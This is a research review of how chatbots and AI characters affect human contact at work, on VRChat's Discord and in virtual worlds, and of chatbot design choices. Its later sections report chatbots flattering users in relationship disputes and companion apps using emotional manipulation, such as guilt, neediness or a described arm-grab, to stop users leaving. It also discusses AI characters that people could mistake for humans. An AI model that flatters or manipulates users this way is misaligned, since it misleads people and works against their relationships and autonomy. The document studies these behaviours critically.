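People who used AI privately scored 0.31 points lower than those who used it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the conversation. By a rough calculation, private use lowered the score by about 0.39 points compared with no AI, and visible use by only about 0.09. Some participants said that with a shared record they didn't have to explain the problem from scratch and could show that they had tried to solve it first. But participants were responding to imagined situations, and people who say they would still ask a colleague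 may not do so.

Surveys of employees' habits give mixed results. MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests, surveyed over 22,000 employees, and 74% of regular AI users said they now asked a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* cites a 2026 survey of 1,068 Australian employees in which 42% still went to a manager or colleague first, and 44% said it depended on the task. Both results could be right, because a person can ask AI some questions and still prefer colleagues for others.

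An engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, liked working with people and told the company "it's sad that I 'need' them less now", according to Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025). Some engineers there also reported fewer chances for mentoring. They make heavy use of unusually capable AI, so their experience may be an early example of what happens elsewhere, or it may be unusual.

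Workplace records are harder to interpret. An article on VKTR, a site about workplace technology, reports that two-way relationships became less common in message data from 73 organisations with almost three million employees. But the data do not show which employees used AI, and remote work or redundancies could also explain the decline. By contrast, Brafton, a marketing agency, summarises a 2026 survey by the design firm Gensler in which heavy AI users spent less of their time working alone and more of it socialising with colleagues. But people with sociable jobs may have taken up AI sooner.

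### Two help channels on VRChat's Discord server

VRChat offers a closer comparison because its members could ask either people or a chatbot in the same community. Its official Discord server had more than 308,000 members by January 2025. In August 2023 the company opened a channel there where members help each other, and four weeks later it added another where a chatbot called Kapa.ai answers questions.

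Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) collected every public message in both channels up to 13 June 2024 for *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord*. Their lead author, He Zhang, did not lead the Character.AI surveys. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | People's channel | AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 81,784 | 28,261 |
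| Opening questions | 8,482 | 2,905 |
| Replies | 73,302 | 25,356 |
| Topics | 19 | 3 |
| Replies in a thread | Over 1,700 in some | Under 200 in most |
| Replies written by the bot | None reported | 19,920 |
| Replies written by people, per question | 8.6 | 1.9 |

The channels had almost the same number of replies per question, 8.6 and 8.7, when the bot's messages were counted. The bot wrote nearly four-fifths of the replies in its channel, splitting each answer into three messages because of Discord's limit on message length. Without the bot's messages, the AI channel had about two replies per question, and some of these came from the person who had asked.

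The longest discussions were also about a different kind of problem. In one, members spent about six months and more than 650 posts on a technical fault that none of them could fix alone. Early on, many wrote little more than "same problem here". Members also suggested fixes that worked for some people. One wrote "omg bro the jolting has just about completely stopped!!!", but a related fault then appeared.

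#### Topics, relevance and reactions

The researchers counted topics with software that groups words that tend to appear together in messages. They tried every number of topics from two to twenty and chose the number that gave the most coherent groups. In the channel where people asked each other for help, the groups covered avatars, headsets, graphics cards, lost passwords and much else.

The gap between 19 topics and three probably exaggerates the difference in what people asked. One of the three topics in the AI channel is mostly words such as "kapa", "hi", "bot", "answer" and "knowledge", which look like the bot's stock phrases. Another is made up of terms from programming errors, so avatars, worlds, headsets and everything else fall into a single group. The software will find less variety in a channel where one author repeats the same greeting thousands of times, whatever its members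 ask.

The researchers also measured how closely each reply matched the opening question by converting both into numbers that represent their meaning. Most people's replies in the peer channel averaged between 0 and 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. Replies in the AI channel were often closer to the question but received at most two emoji reactions on Discord, while some less relevant replies in the peer channel received more.

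An answer that closely matches the question is not necessarily more helpful. Kapa.ai usually began by restating the question, which raises its score whether or not the answer helps. A member who told someone stuck on a loading screen to "try holding escape" would score low even if the advice worked. The small number of reactions is also weak evidence that people disliked the bot's answers, because reactions are partly social and people have less reason to thank a machine. Fewer members may also have been reading its channel.

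Conversations with the bot ended in a more neutral tone, while those between people stayed slightly negative. But the bot wrote about 70% of the entries in its channel, and its even tone would pull the average towards neutral whatever its users felt. The software that rated tone also handled jokes and sarcasm poorly.

#### How the researchers mapped who helped whom

Zhang and colleagues drew a network for each channel, in which every account is a point and lines connect each questioner with the people who replied. If Mia asks why her avatar will not load, and Leo and Priya both answer, the network has a line from Mia to each of them. It has no line between Leo and Priya, even if they then spend an hour comparing their own avatars in the same thread.

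The researchers then looked for clusters of people with many links to each other and few to everyone else. They removed the link that lay on the largest number of shortest routes between pairs of people, and repeated this until the network split into separate groups. Such links tend to connect one group to another, so many of the routes between the groups run through them.

The peer channel had many clusters, connected by a few very active helpers. The most active helper wrote 7,943 replies, or 11% of the total. The AI channel had far fewer clusters, and most connections were to the bot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people in the peer channel collaborated, while those in the AI channel came for an answer and left.

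The conclusion is plausible, but the design of the channels made this result very likely, because a bot that answers nearly every question will always be at the centre of a network built from replies. The network records only who replied to whom, so it can't show whether members of a cluster became friends or were even interested in the same subjects, and it would miss a friendship between Leo and Priya.

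#### Why people asked in both channels

Some members put the same question to both people and the bot, and their messages suggest why. One, who had entered the wrong age on an account, asked other members, got no reply and then tried the bot. Another asked the bot how a program could identify which button a player had pressed. The bot suggested two methods, but the member thought VRChat's scripting system supported neither and asked in the peer channel instead.

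A third member, who had lost access to an account, told the other members that five earlier inquiries had gone unanswered and pleaded for advice, but gave the bot only the facts and a request to change an email address. People seem to have expected sympathy, or at least patience, from each other and only a solution from the bot.

Other members did not always reply. One man wrote a long, careful post about a controller that kept bending his avatar's index finger and asked whether anyone else had the same problem, but nobody answered. An imperfect answer from a chatbot might have been better for him than no answer.

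### What peer help does besides solving the problem

In a social VR community, a technical question can also be a way to meet people. VRChat users need to know how to connect a headset, how to present themselves through an avatar, and how others expect them to behave. Someone who asks how to upload a first avatar may also hear which avatars annoy people in crowded worlds, and perhaps be invited to one. A student interviewed by Hou and colleagues described this benefit of asking people as getting "knowledge that you weren't really intending to get".

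Replies can help even when they don't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that a frustrated member who reads "same problem here" learns that the fault is not theirs, and that the reply makes the problem more visible to experts and to the company. A newcomer can also write such a reply on their first day. Hou and colleagues draw on a theory by Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger that people join a community by taking small parts in its ordinary activities and gradually take on larger ones.

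Easy questions matter most for human contact because they give beginners a reason to speak and slightly more experienced members something they can answer. These were the questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow, and Han and colleagues worry that beginners have lost an entry point as a result. VRChat's bot also received many easy questions, including one from a member ranked "new user" who asked how to upload an avatar. If a bot answers all such questions, the peer channel may be left with problems that only experts can discuss.

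A bot could also keep a peer channel active. The member who wrote 7,943 replies probably explained the same things many times, and might have had more patience for unusual problems if software had handled the common ones. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) similarly argues that AI can either replace or support participation on Stack Overflow, and that site-wide totals cannot show how the balance differs between kinds of user.

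Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on earlier research on online communities for the claim that people who get help from other members make friends, learn the community's norms and stay longer. They did not measure these outcomes themselves. The messages they studied show people helping and sympathising with each other, but not what happened the next time those people used a headset.

### Did the bot take anything away from the peer channel?

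Members chose where to ask, and they tended to take short "how do I" questions to the bot and complicated faults to people. Complicated faults lead to longer discussions whoever answers, so the difference in thread length reflects the type of question as well as who answered it. The researchers did not compare similar questions across the two channels.

The bot was also limited to text, whereas members of the peer channel often posted a screenshot or video with a few words and got help from people who could see the problem. Zhang and colleagues do not know what kind of software Kapa.ai used, or whether it changed during the study. An assistant from late 2026 that can examine a screenshot would probably attract more of the questions that members asked each other in 2023. It would still answer support questions in a text channel, unlike an AI character that users meet inside the virtual world.

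Activity in the AI channel doesn't show that the peer channel lost any. The peer channel had existed for only four weeks when the bot arrived, which is too short to establish how busy it would have been otherwise. It remained the busier of the two, with peaks in late December 2023 and mid-2024, while interest in the bot fell soon after its launch and recovered only slightly. Without the bot, some of the 2,905 questions it received would probably have gone to people, but others might have gone to a search engine or never been asked.

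Zhao and colleagues' trial provides better evidence that people can turn to AI with questions they would otherwise ask each other, since some participants went back to asking relatives and colleagues when they lost their AI assistants. On VRChat's server, though, the bigger competitor may have been ChatGPT, and members who asked it for help left no message in either channel.

VRChat could test the effect by showing the AI channel to a random half of new members and hiding it from the rest. Counting questions in the peer channel would show whether the bot reduced them, but the company would also need to record whether newcomers were still visiting months later and how many people they spent time with. It should also count people who read the peer channel without posting, because message counts would miss them. One student told Hou and colleagues that she used to browse other people's questions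 on Slack but stopped as she used ChatGPT more.

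## Studies of AI characters in virtual worlds

An AI character in a virtual world can explain how to upload an avatar, as the chatbot on VRChat's Discord server could, but it can also walk up to a newcomer and wave. The newcomer may not realise that software controls it. Researchers have tested how people respond to such characters, mostly with one person and one character at a time. They know much less about how AI characters affect the way people in a shared world interact with each other.

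### What a shared room adds to a call

Social VR lets people meet without arranging it. They enter a place, often without knowing who will be there, and can move towards a conversation they overhear, whereas people on a phone or video call have usually decided whom to talk to. According to *A multidisciplinary approach to understanding the technology, opportunities, challenges, and implications* (2025), a review of research on shared virtual worlds, users see and hear those nearby in detail, can quickly travel to others on the same server, and may be notified of what their friends are doing elsewhere.

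A headset gives each person a life-sized virtual body that moves as they move. People then tend to feel that they are in the virtual world, that events there are really happening, and that the virtual body is their own. They know none of this is true but cannot help feeling it. When they also feel that the other figures are really there, they experience co-presence, the sense of being there together.

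People also keep their habits of personal space in virtual worlds. *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Nowak and Fox, 2018) reports that two male avatars stand further apart than other pairs do, as men tend to offline. People can step closer to listen or back away from someone who bores them.

Software can imitate much of the social contact in a virtual world. According to the 2025 review, a virtual scene feels more real when something happens that the visitor did not cause, such as a member of a crowd smiling at them. A developer can program that smile, but software cannot supply a stranger who comes back the following week with two friends. If AI characters filled a VRChat bar, a visitor would still find bodies, gestures and small talk, but would have less chance of getting to know another person.

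### Whether it matters who controls the figure

Two theories make different predictions about how people respond to AI characters. The media equation, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed in the 1990s, holds that people respond socially to anything that gives enough social cues, whether or not a person controls it. The threshold model of social influence holds that the response also depends on whether people believe a person is in control, so an AI character must behave more realistically than a human-controlled avatar to get the same response. To test these theories, researchers often have software control a figure but tell some participants that a person is controlling it.

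In 2015, Jesse Fox and colleagues pooled earlier experiments on avatars and computer-controlled figures. According to Nowak and Fox's summary, figures were more persuasive when a person controlled them, and also when participants merely believed that a person did. Those experiments predate modern language models. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, that the 2015 analysis combined feelings, physical reactions and task performance into a single measure of social influence.

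Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) pooled 20 studies of immersive virtual reality, with 911 participants, and analysed each outcome separately. People who believed that a person controlled the figure felt more social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. They also thought better of the figure, by 0.30 standard deviations, but did not behave measurably differently towards it. Each theory may therefore be partly right. Felnhofer and colleagues suggest that beliefs about who is in control affect people's considered judgements but not their automatic behaviour.

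Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies that compared a human partner with a chatbot, robot or virtual character that did the same task equally well. People found the machines less likeable, less competent and less socially present, and treated them less generously, for example by sharing less in economic games. Yet people were about as satisfied with the interaction, disclosed about as much and were about as willing to repeat it. The evidence on enjoyment was less clear. Machines were less likeable than people in games, but not measurably so in tasks that centred on communication.

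Someone could therefore enjoy an evening among AI characters and still miss the sense of being with another mind. A company that asked users only about their satisfaction might not notice that this was missing.

### Replacing a person halfway through a conversation

On a real platform, users may not be told who controls a figure, and control can change. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, tested whether people notice such changes. (Jingyi Zhang, who led this work at University College London, did not lead the Character.AI or VRChat studies.) In a virtual meeting room, 24 people interviewed a figure who answered as a university student. Each person held four interviews and asked the same five questions every time.

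A researcher in another room either answered live through her headset or played clips she had recorded. Before each interview, participants were told truthfully whether a person or a computer would be in control at the start. In two of the four interviews, control switched without warning after the second answer, once from the recordings to the live researcher and once the other way.

Participants' ratings of how much the figure seemed to be controlled by a human largely followed what they had been told at the start. The team then told them that control might have changed and asked them to move a slider between "Real Human" and "Computer Program" while watching recordings of their interviews. Their answers still did not shift significantly when control switched.

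How much participants liked the figure depended more on what it did. In interviews that began with a computer, they liked the figure more when the live researcher took over than when the recordings continued (p = 0.023), but they did not rate it as significantly more human. They liked it best when she controlled it throughout. Live responses seem to have improved the conversation even for people who did not know the responses were live.

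With 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change in belief. The recordings captured a real woman's voice and movements, so they were probably harder to spot than a character running on a language model. Participants also had to keep to five questions, so they could not ask an awkward follow-up, as a suspicious VRChat user would.

Even so, the result matters for Dittos, AI doubles that other researchers have proposed and that Zhang and colleagues describe. A Ditto would look and sound like an absent person and stand in for them at virtual meetings. If someone let a Ditto take over halfway through an evening with friends, the friends might not notice.

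#### The signs people look for

While they watched the recordings, participants explained what made the figure seem human or artificial. The numbers show how many of the 24 mentioned each sign.

| What they watched | Seemed human | Seemed like a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of movement | Frequent or continuous movement (11) | Little or no movement (13) |
| Gestures and speech | Gestures that fitted the words or mood (12) | Gestures that did not fit (4) |
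| Eye contact | Holding the participant's gaze (13) | Not making eye contact (15) |
| Eye movement | Natural movement (20) | No movement, or unnatural movement (11) |
| Pause before an answer | Visible thinking, such as looking away (19) | An empty pause (13) |

Fourteen people also mentioned facial expressions, most often smiles. But people could read the same behaviour in opposite ways. Ten took the greeting wave as a sign of a person, and five took it as a sign of a computer, including three who saw it both ways. One participant thought gestures perfectly in time with speech were "too good to be true". Three said a real person would sometimes look away.

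What participants had heard beforehand also affected what they looked for. One reported checking for poor lip synchronisation after hearing that a computer was in control. Another thought that believing a human was in control had made the delays seem like pauses for thought. These explanations help show how a first impression could survive the switch, since people can find a reason for almost any movement.

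### Gesture, delay and memory in characters that use language models

A headset user's avatar copies the user's movements, so it can unintentionally show restlessness or interest. A language model produces words, so developers have to add the movement. Wan, Song and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents*, added movement and speech cues to a virtual teacher running on GPT-4o. They instructed the model to insert tags into its answers, marking where the teacher should pause, say "umm", change speed or make a gesture. Another program replaced each gesture tag with a movement from a library of nine, which included gestures for thinking, emphasis and summing up.

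Thirty-six students questioned four versions of the teacher in a virtual classroom. The table shows the average ratings, converted to a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of the teacher | How human it seemed | How useful it seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat speech, default gestures | 1.60 | 2.05 |
| Flat speech, varied gestures | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| Varied speech, default gestures | 3.05 | 3.55 |
| Varied speech, varied gestures | 3.20 | 4.25 |

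Varied speech made the teacher seem more human than varied gestures did, and combining the two brought only a small further gain. Social presence rose in a similar way but also stayed fairly low. Some students said the gestures were repetitive and did not flow into each other. The experiment shows that expression helps, but it had no human teacher for comparison, so it doesn't show how far the virtual teacher still falls short of one.

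One student said that the pauses made the teacher seem to be "speaking while thinking". Most of the London participants had also taken visible thinking as a sign that someone was human. But a tag in the text produced the virtual teacher's "umm". Once developers can add such signs at will, users will find it harder to tell people from software.

#### Seven seconds for an answer

Delayed responses have been a more obvious sign that a character is AI. For *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance*, Korkiakoski, Sheikhi and colleagues (2025) built a VR game in which the player questions a man suspected of stealing a case of beer, with advice from a police partner. Both characters used GPT-4 Turbo. Eighteen people played the game in April 2024.

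The suspect took 6.9 seconds on average to answer, roughly 35 times the usual gap between turns in human conversation. Turning the player's speech into text took 1.4 seconds, writing the answer took 3.1 and converting it to speech took 2.4. The longest wait was 24 seconds. Players overestimated the delays, guessing 8.7 seconds on average. They still rated the characters' believability at 6.67 out of 10, with higher marks for intelligence and behaviour than for emotion and personality.

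These delays date from 2024. Newer speech models have removed much of the wait, at least in ordinary voice apps. A character in a virtual world may still respond more slowly because it also has to choose where to walk and what to do with its hands.

Memory may be the more lasting problem. The suspect could "remember" the interrogation only because the game sent the whole conversation back to the model with every new question, which the researchers expected to slow replies as the conversation grew. This works for a twenty-minute game, but a regular at a virtual bar would expect other regulars to remember what happened last month. Özkaya, Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner (2025) reviewed 62 studies in *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* and named memory and speed among the main obstacles. An AI character without these problems would be better company, and also a closer substitute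 for human regulars.

### A guide in a quiet world

The best evidence that AI characters can improve a virtual world comes from Cluster, a commercial platform where users build worlds for each other. Many of these worlds are empty when a visitor arrives. *Navigation Pixie* (Yanagawa, Hiroi and colleagues, 2025), a study whose team included researchers from Cluster's own laboratory, tested a small flying guide on the platform. The guide ran on GPT-4o and had a description of each world's main sights. It could answer questions about them and lead visitors to any they asked for.

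The team recruited 99 people who used Cluster on a computer and 94 who used a headset, and assigned each of them at random to one of two worlds, a museum or a café in the sky. Chance also decided what kind of guide they met:

- A guide they could talk to and direct freely (33 on a computer, 47 in a headset).
- A guide using the same language model that followed a fixed route (32 and 47).
- No guide at all (34, all on a computer).

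Visitors could leave whenever they liked, and the researchers asked them to leave after 30 minutes. Those with the free guide stayed 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the others and spent three to five times as long exploring on their own after the guide had finished speaking. The second figure probably overstates the difference, because exploring time stopped counting whenever a visitor asked to move on, and the fixed tour consisted of moving on from one stop to the next. The difference in length of stay does not have this problem.

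Visitors' ratings were more mixed. On a computer, they found the free guide more lifelike and likeable than the fixed one. With a headset, they found it more lifelike, human and intelligent in the café, but not in the museum. The researchers suggest that people judge a guide by its information in a museum but as company in a café. Visitors also complained about unnatural speech, mistakes and slow replies, which took 6.4 seconds on average.

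#### How much warmth the guide added

Yanagawa and colleagues write that their study "clearly demonstrates" that such guides can provide "community-like warmth". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on length of stay. Some visitors said "see you later" to the guide or followed its account on the platform, and one wrote that "it felt like exploring together". Visitors without a guide often mentioned the lack of social interaction. These comments suggest the guide made the place feel less empty, but the researchers did not measure loneliness or a sense of community.

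The researchers also compared the guide with a fixed tour and with no guidance, but not with another person. A friend showing someone around the museum might have kept them there just as long. More than 70% of participants used the platform at least weekly, and each visited the museum only once, so the experiment provides little evidence about why newcomers leave the platform or whether the guide's appeal would last. The researchers leave worlds with several visitors to future work, and suggest that guides could help those visitors meet each other. Nobody has yet tested whether this guide would introduce two strangers or keep them occupied separately.

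### What users say about AI in headsets and virtual worlds

Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about talking to software through a headset. Participants had to imagine owning a headset. Only 190 had ever owned one, and 96 currently used one. The survey randomly varied three details: whether the headset showed a fully virtual world or added objects to the real one, whether the software understood only set commands or could hold a conversation like ChatGPT, and where the software processed speech.

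Concern about social implications averaged 3.42 out of 5 for virtual reality and 3.48 for headsets that add objects to the real world, both a little above the neutral point of 3. Concern about security and privacy averaged about 3.7. People expected the headsets to be fun (about 4.0) but were lukewarm about using them (about 2.8). On several measures, people who had owned a headset were less positive than those who had not.

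The social concern score is based on three statements: that virtual and real behaviour might become hard to keep apart, that the system might influence the user's behaviour in harmful ways, and that the user might look disconnected from people nearby. None is about AI characters or meeting fewer people, so the score doesn't measure fear that AI will replace people. Concern was about the same whether participants imagined a ChatGPT-style chatbot (3.49) or simple voice commands (3.42). The headset may have worried people more than its software, although Bozkir and Kasneci suspect that some participants assumed the simple system also used a language model.

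VRChat, a social platform, surveyed its users about AI-made content, but not about AI characters. In October 2026, 21,595 people responded within a week, and the company weighted the results to match its player base. *Where we're landing on AI in VRChat* (VRChat, 2026) reports that 95% wanted some kind of label for the use of AI, but respondents disagreed about what needed one. Given eight examples of AI use, they chose 3,141 different combinations, and no more than 10% chose any one combination.

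Although users wanted a label, only 33% said they would deliberately avoid an "AI-assisted" world. Of those who wrote comments, 37% said in some form that AI was fine as a tool if a person did the creative work. Quality was users' top priority, followed very closely by knowing whether a person had made something.

VRChat decided against an "AI-generated" label. It expected that some creators would hide their use of AI, and that some users would look for it and harass people, including people who hadn't used AI. VRChat is instead adding ratings for worlds. It is also considering a "Human-authored" mark but has not scheduled one.

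The survey did not measure whether people who care who built a virtual bar care even more whether its patrons are human, though that is plausible. Someone might refuse to visit an AI-made world but enjoy talking to an AI shopkeeper, while someone else might have no objection to AI-made furniture but hate finding out that a new acquaintance was software.

### Could AI characters crowd out people?

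AI characters could reduce human contact partly by taking up conversations that people would otherwise have with each other. Suppose ten people are in a virtual bar, and each has time for four conversations with randomly chosen characters. If all the characters are people, so are all four conversation partners. Adding ten AI characters makes the bar look busier but lowers the average number of conversations with people to about two each, and adding thirty instead lowers it to about one.

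The calculation assumes that visitors cannot tell AI characters from people, or do not care. If the characters are easy to recognise, people who came for company can avoid them. Disguised characters are more damaging, and they could also spoil conversations between people by leading them to mistake each other for machines, as some did in the German experiment with written answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people treat machines less generously, so newcomers mistaken for bots might be welcomed less warmly. Nobody has tested this in a crowded virtual world.

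In a quiet world, an AI guide can instead increase human contact by keeping visitors there longer. Suppose visitors arrive at random, one every twenty minutes on average, and each leaves after ten minutes. The chance that a visitor's stay overlaps with anyone else's is about 63%. If a guide persuades everyone to stay for sixteen minutes, an increase like the one on Cluster, the chance rises to about 80%. This would create more opportunities to meet, provided that visitors stopped talking to the guide when somebody else appeared.

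#### What AI characters do to a group

Yan and Fan (2025), in *Chatbots integrated in the metaverse*, approach the question through interaction ritual chain theory, which explains how groups bond. According to the theory, people come to feel solidarity when they are together in one place, pay attention to the same thing, share a mood, and have some boundary with outsiders. Concerts and inside jokes among regulars meet all four conditions.

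Yan and Fan propose that chatbots could support such groups, but note that current ones mostly talk to one person at a time and struggle to stay consistent in long conversations. The theory implies that a character that draws each visitor into a private chat would weaken a group by dividing its attention, while one that runs a quiz for the whole room could strengthen it. The number of AI characters might therefore matter less than whether they talk to individuals or the whole group. This is an inference from the theory, and the paper offers a model for designers but no data on how groups fared.

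#### Evidence from existing platforms

AI characters are not new to virtual worlds. Yanagawa and colleagues mention an earlier interactive guide in Second Life and characters in VRChat that help people practise English. Roblox, which had more than 80 million daily users according to Yan and Fan, lets creators connect their worlds to chatbots from Google or OpenAI. The 2025 review concludes that a single connected metaverse does not yet exist. Someone who leaves a world because of its bots may therefore also have to leave behind their avatar and friends.

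Games have used computer-controlled opponents for even longer. Nowak and Fox cite experiments in which people were more physiologically aroused when they believed they were interacting with a person rather than a bot. This suggests that human opponents are more exciting. The experiments do not show whether players make fewer friends when bots fill empty places in a match, or whether bots keep a game running until more people arrive.

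No published study seems to have measured how much contact people had with each other on platforms such as Roblox, Second Life, VRChat, Cluster and Meta's Horizon Worlds before and after AI characters arrived. The claims that bots reduce human contact and that they bring people together are therefore both untested on these platforms.

Companies already record how long people stay, but visit length doesn't measure how much contact people have with each other. On Cluster, an AI guide made visits at least 50% longer, apparently with no other visitors in the room.

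## Design choices that change the outcome, and the rules that require them

Developers decide how warmly a chatbot talks, whether it flatters people, what it remembers and how it responds when a user says goodbye. Researchers have tested all four choices in randomised experiments. New York and California instead require regular reminders that a chatbot is not human, and nobody seems to have tested those reminders in a trial.

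### A warm or a distant manner

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports the largest test of a chatbot's manner. The team made five versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and gradually confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

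They controlled the warmth with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers trained to capture the difference between seeking a relationship and avoiding one:

changed activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

A λ of +1 gives the warmest version, 0 leaves the model unchanged, and −1 gives the coldest. Users find this setting harder to override than a written instruction. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models showed more relationship-seeking behavior, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with a λ of 0.28.

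In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person a version and a topic (personal matters or British politics), and randomly set whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. The table shows the differences in ratings between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0).

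| Outcome | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

Warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants were most attached to a moderately warm version (λ of 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off.

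Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about the 23% of participants who grew sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less. They estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person in every 23 to show this pattern. For warm versions combined with personal conversations, the estimate was one more in every 11. The pattern resembles early dependence, although a month of growing sadness is not a clinical disorder.

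Warmth had no measurable effect on a combined score for loneliness and social connection (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.02 to 0.10). So making a chatbot colder would probably do little to reduce loneliness within a month, though it might prevent some attachment. The comparison was only between versions of a chatbot, so it cannot show how using any of them differs from not using one.

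The subject of conversation mattered slightly more for mood. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Compared with 1,506 people in a second trial who talked to the AI only once, the personal group ended up no worse and the politics group ended up better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations took up time people could have spent on something more beneficial. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

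The results give developers a reason to be careful about how they train models. Companies often train on people's ratings of single conversations, and warmth appeals most in a first conversation. Ratings collected after four weeks would favour warmth much less.

### Flattery

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them more than the facts justify. Sycophancy could affect human contact most directly when someone asks for advice about a quarrel.

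*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments that compared flattering AI with more candid AI. People who received flattering advice were 28% less willing to take steps to repair a conflict when the chat was hypothetical, and 10% less willing when it was live. This may be partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

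The economists who ran the French trial had suggested that AI might take a user's side and so make a quarrel harder to resolve. These experiments support the first half of that idea, but they measured what people intended to do, and someone who feels vindicated after a chat may still contact the other person later.

Flattery is also fairly common in this kind of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude flattered them in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, sometimes by agreeing that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Claude was twice as likely to flatter people who disputed its advice (18% against 9%), which they did more often on relationships than on other subjects.

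Anthropic then wrote practice scenarios with this kind of pressure and used them to train newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a stress test that gave each model the beginning of a real conversation where an earlier Claude had flattered the user. The improvement may be larger or smaller in ordinary use. Claude also graded the responses, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the change came from the new training data. The company did not follow up with users to find out whether they reconciled with anyone.

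### Memory across sessions

Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because memory builds familiarity and so speeds up attachment. Their reasoning is plausible, since friends also grow closer by remembering what they tell each other.

Kirk and colleagues' trial tested memory directly and gives the proposal little support. Participants noticed whether the AI remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it did and 33.0 when it did not. But memory made the AI no more engaging or likeable, and had no effect on emotional or social health. It made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, which was a fifth of the effect of a warm manner. People also mistook warmth for memory. Even when the AI remembered nothing, they thought the warm versions knew them better than the cold ones did.

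Memory may matter more after two years than after four weeks, because there is much more to remember. Companies evidently think users value it. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* (March 2025) lists longer memory among the benefits of paid subscriptions to the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Nomi.

A memory limit could also lead attached users to put more effort into their relationship with a chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, quotes a user who kept reminding a character of their shared past because the character kept forgetting it.

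### Messages that discourage leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in between 11% and 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half among some of the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company knows they are about to leave, and a reply can still change their mind.

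The researchers had GPT-4o play a user in 1,200 short conversations on six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, the wellbeing app Flourish, never did, which brings the average for all six to 31%. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* discloses that De Freitas advises the company behind Flourish and owns shares in it, but the figures for the other five apps do not depend on the comparison with Flourish.

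The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and the person could then stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
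| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A protest that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the polite farewell did, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint made people curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry enough to reply. Many stayed to be polite. When the chatbot wrote that it had grabbed one person's arm, that person promised to return after eight that evening.

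Even the hint added less than a minute and a half, so the extra time alone would not displace much human contact. People may also learn to ignore a trick they see every evening. In a later experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, which gives companies some reason to drop them. However, people reacted worst to needy or coercive messages. Only 4% of those who replied to the hint reacted badly, so market pressure may remove the needy and coercive messages but leave the hint, which is the most effective tactic.

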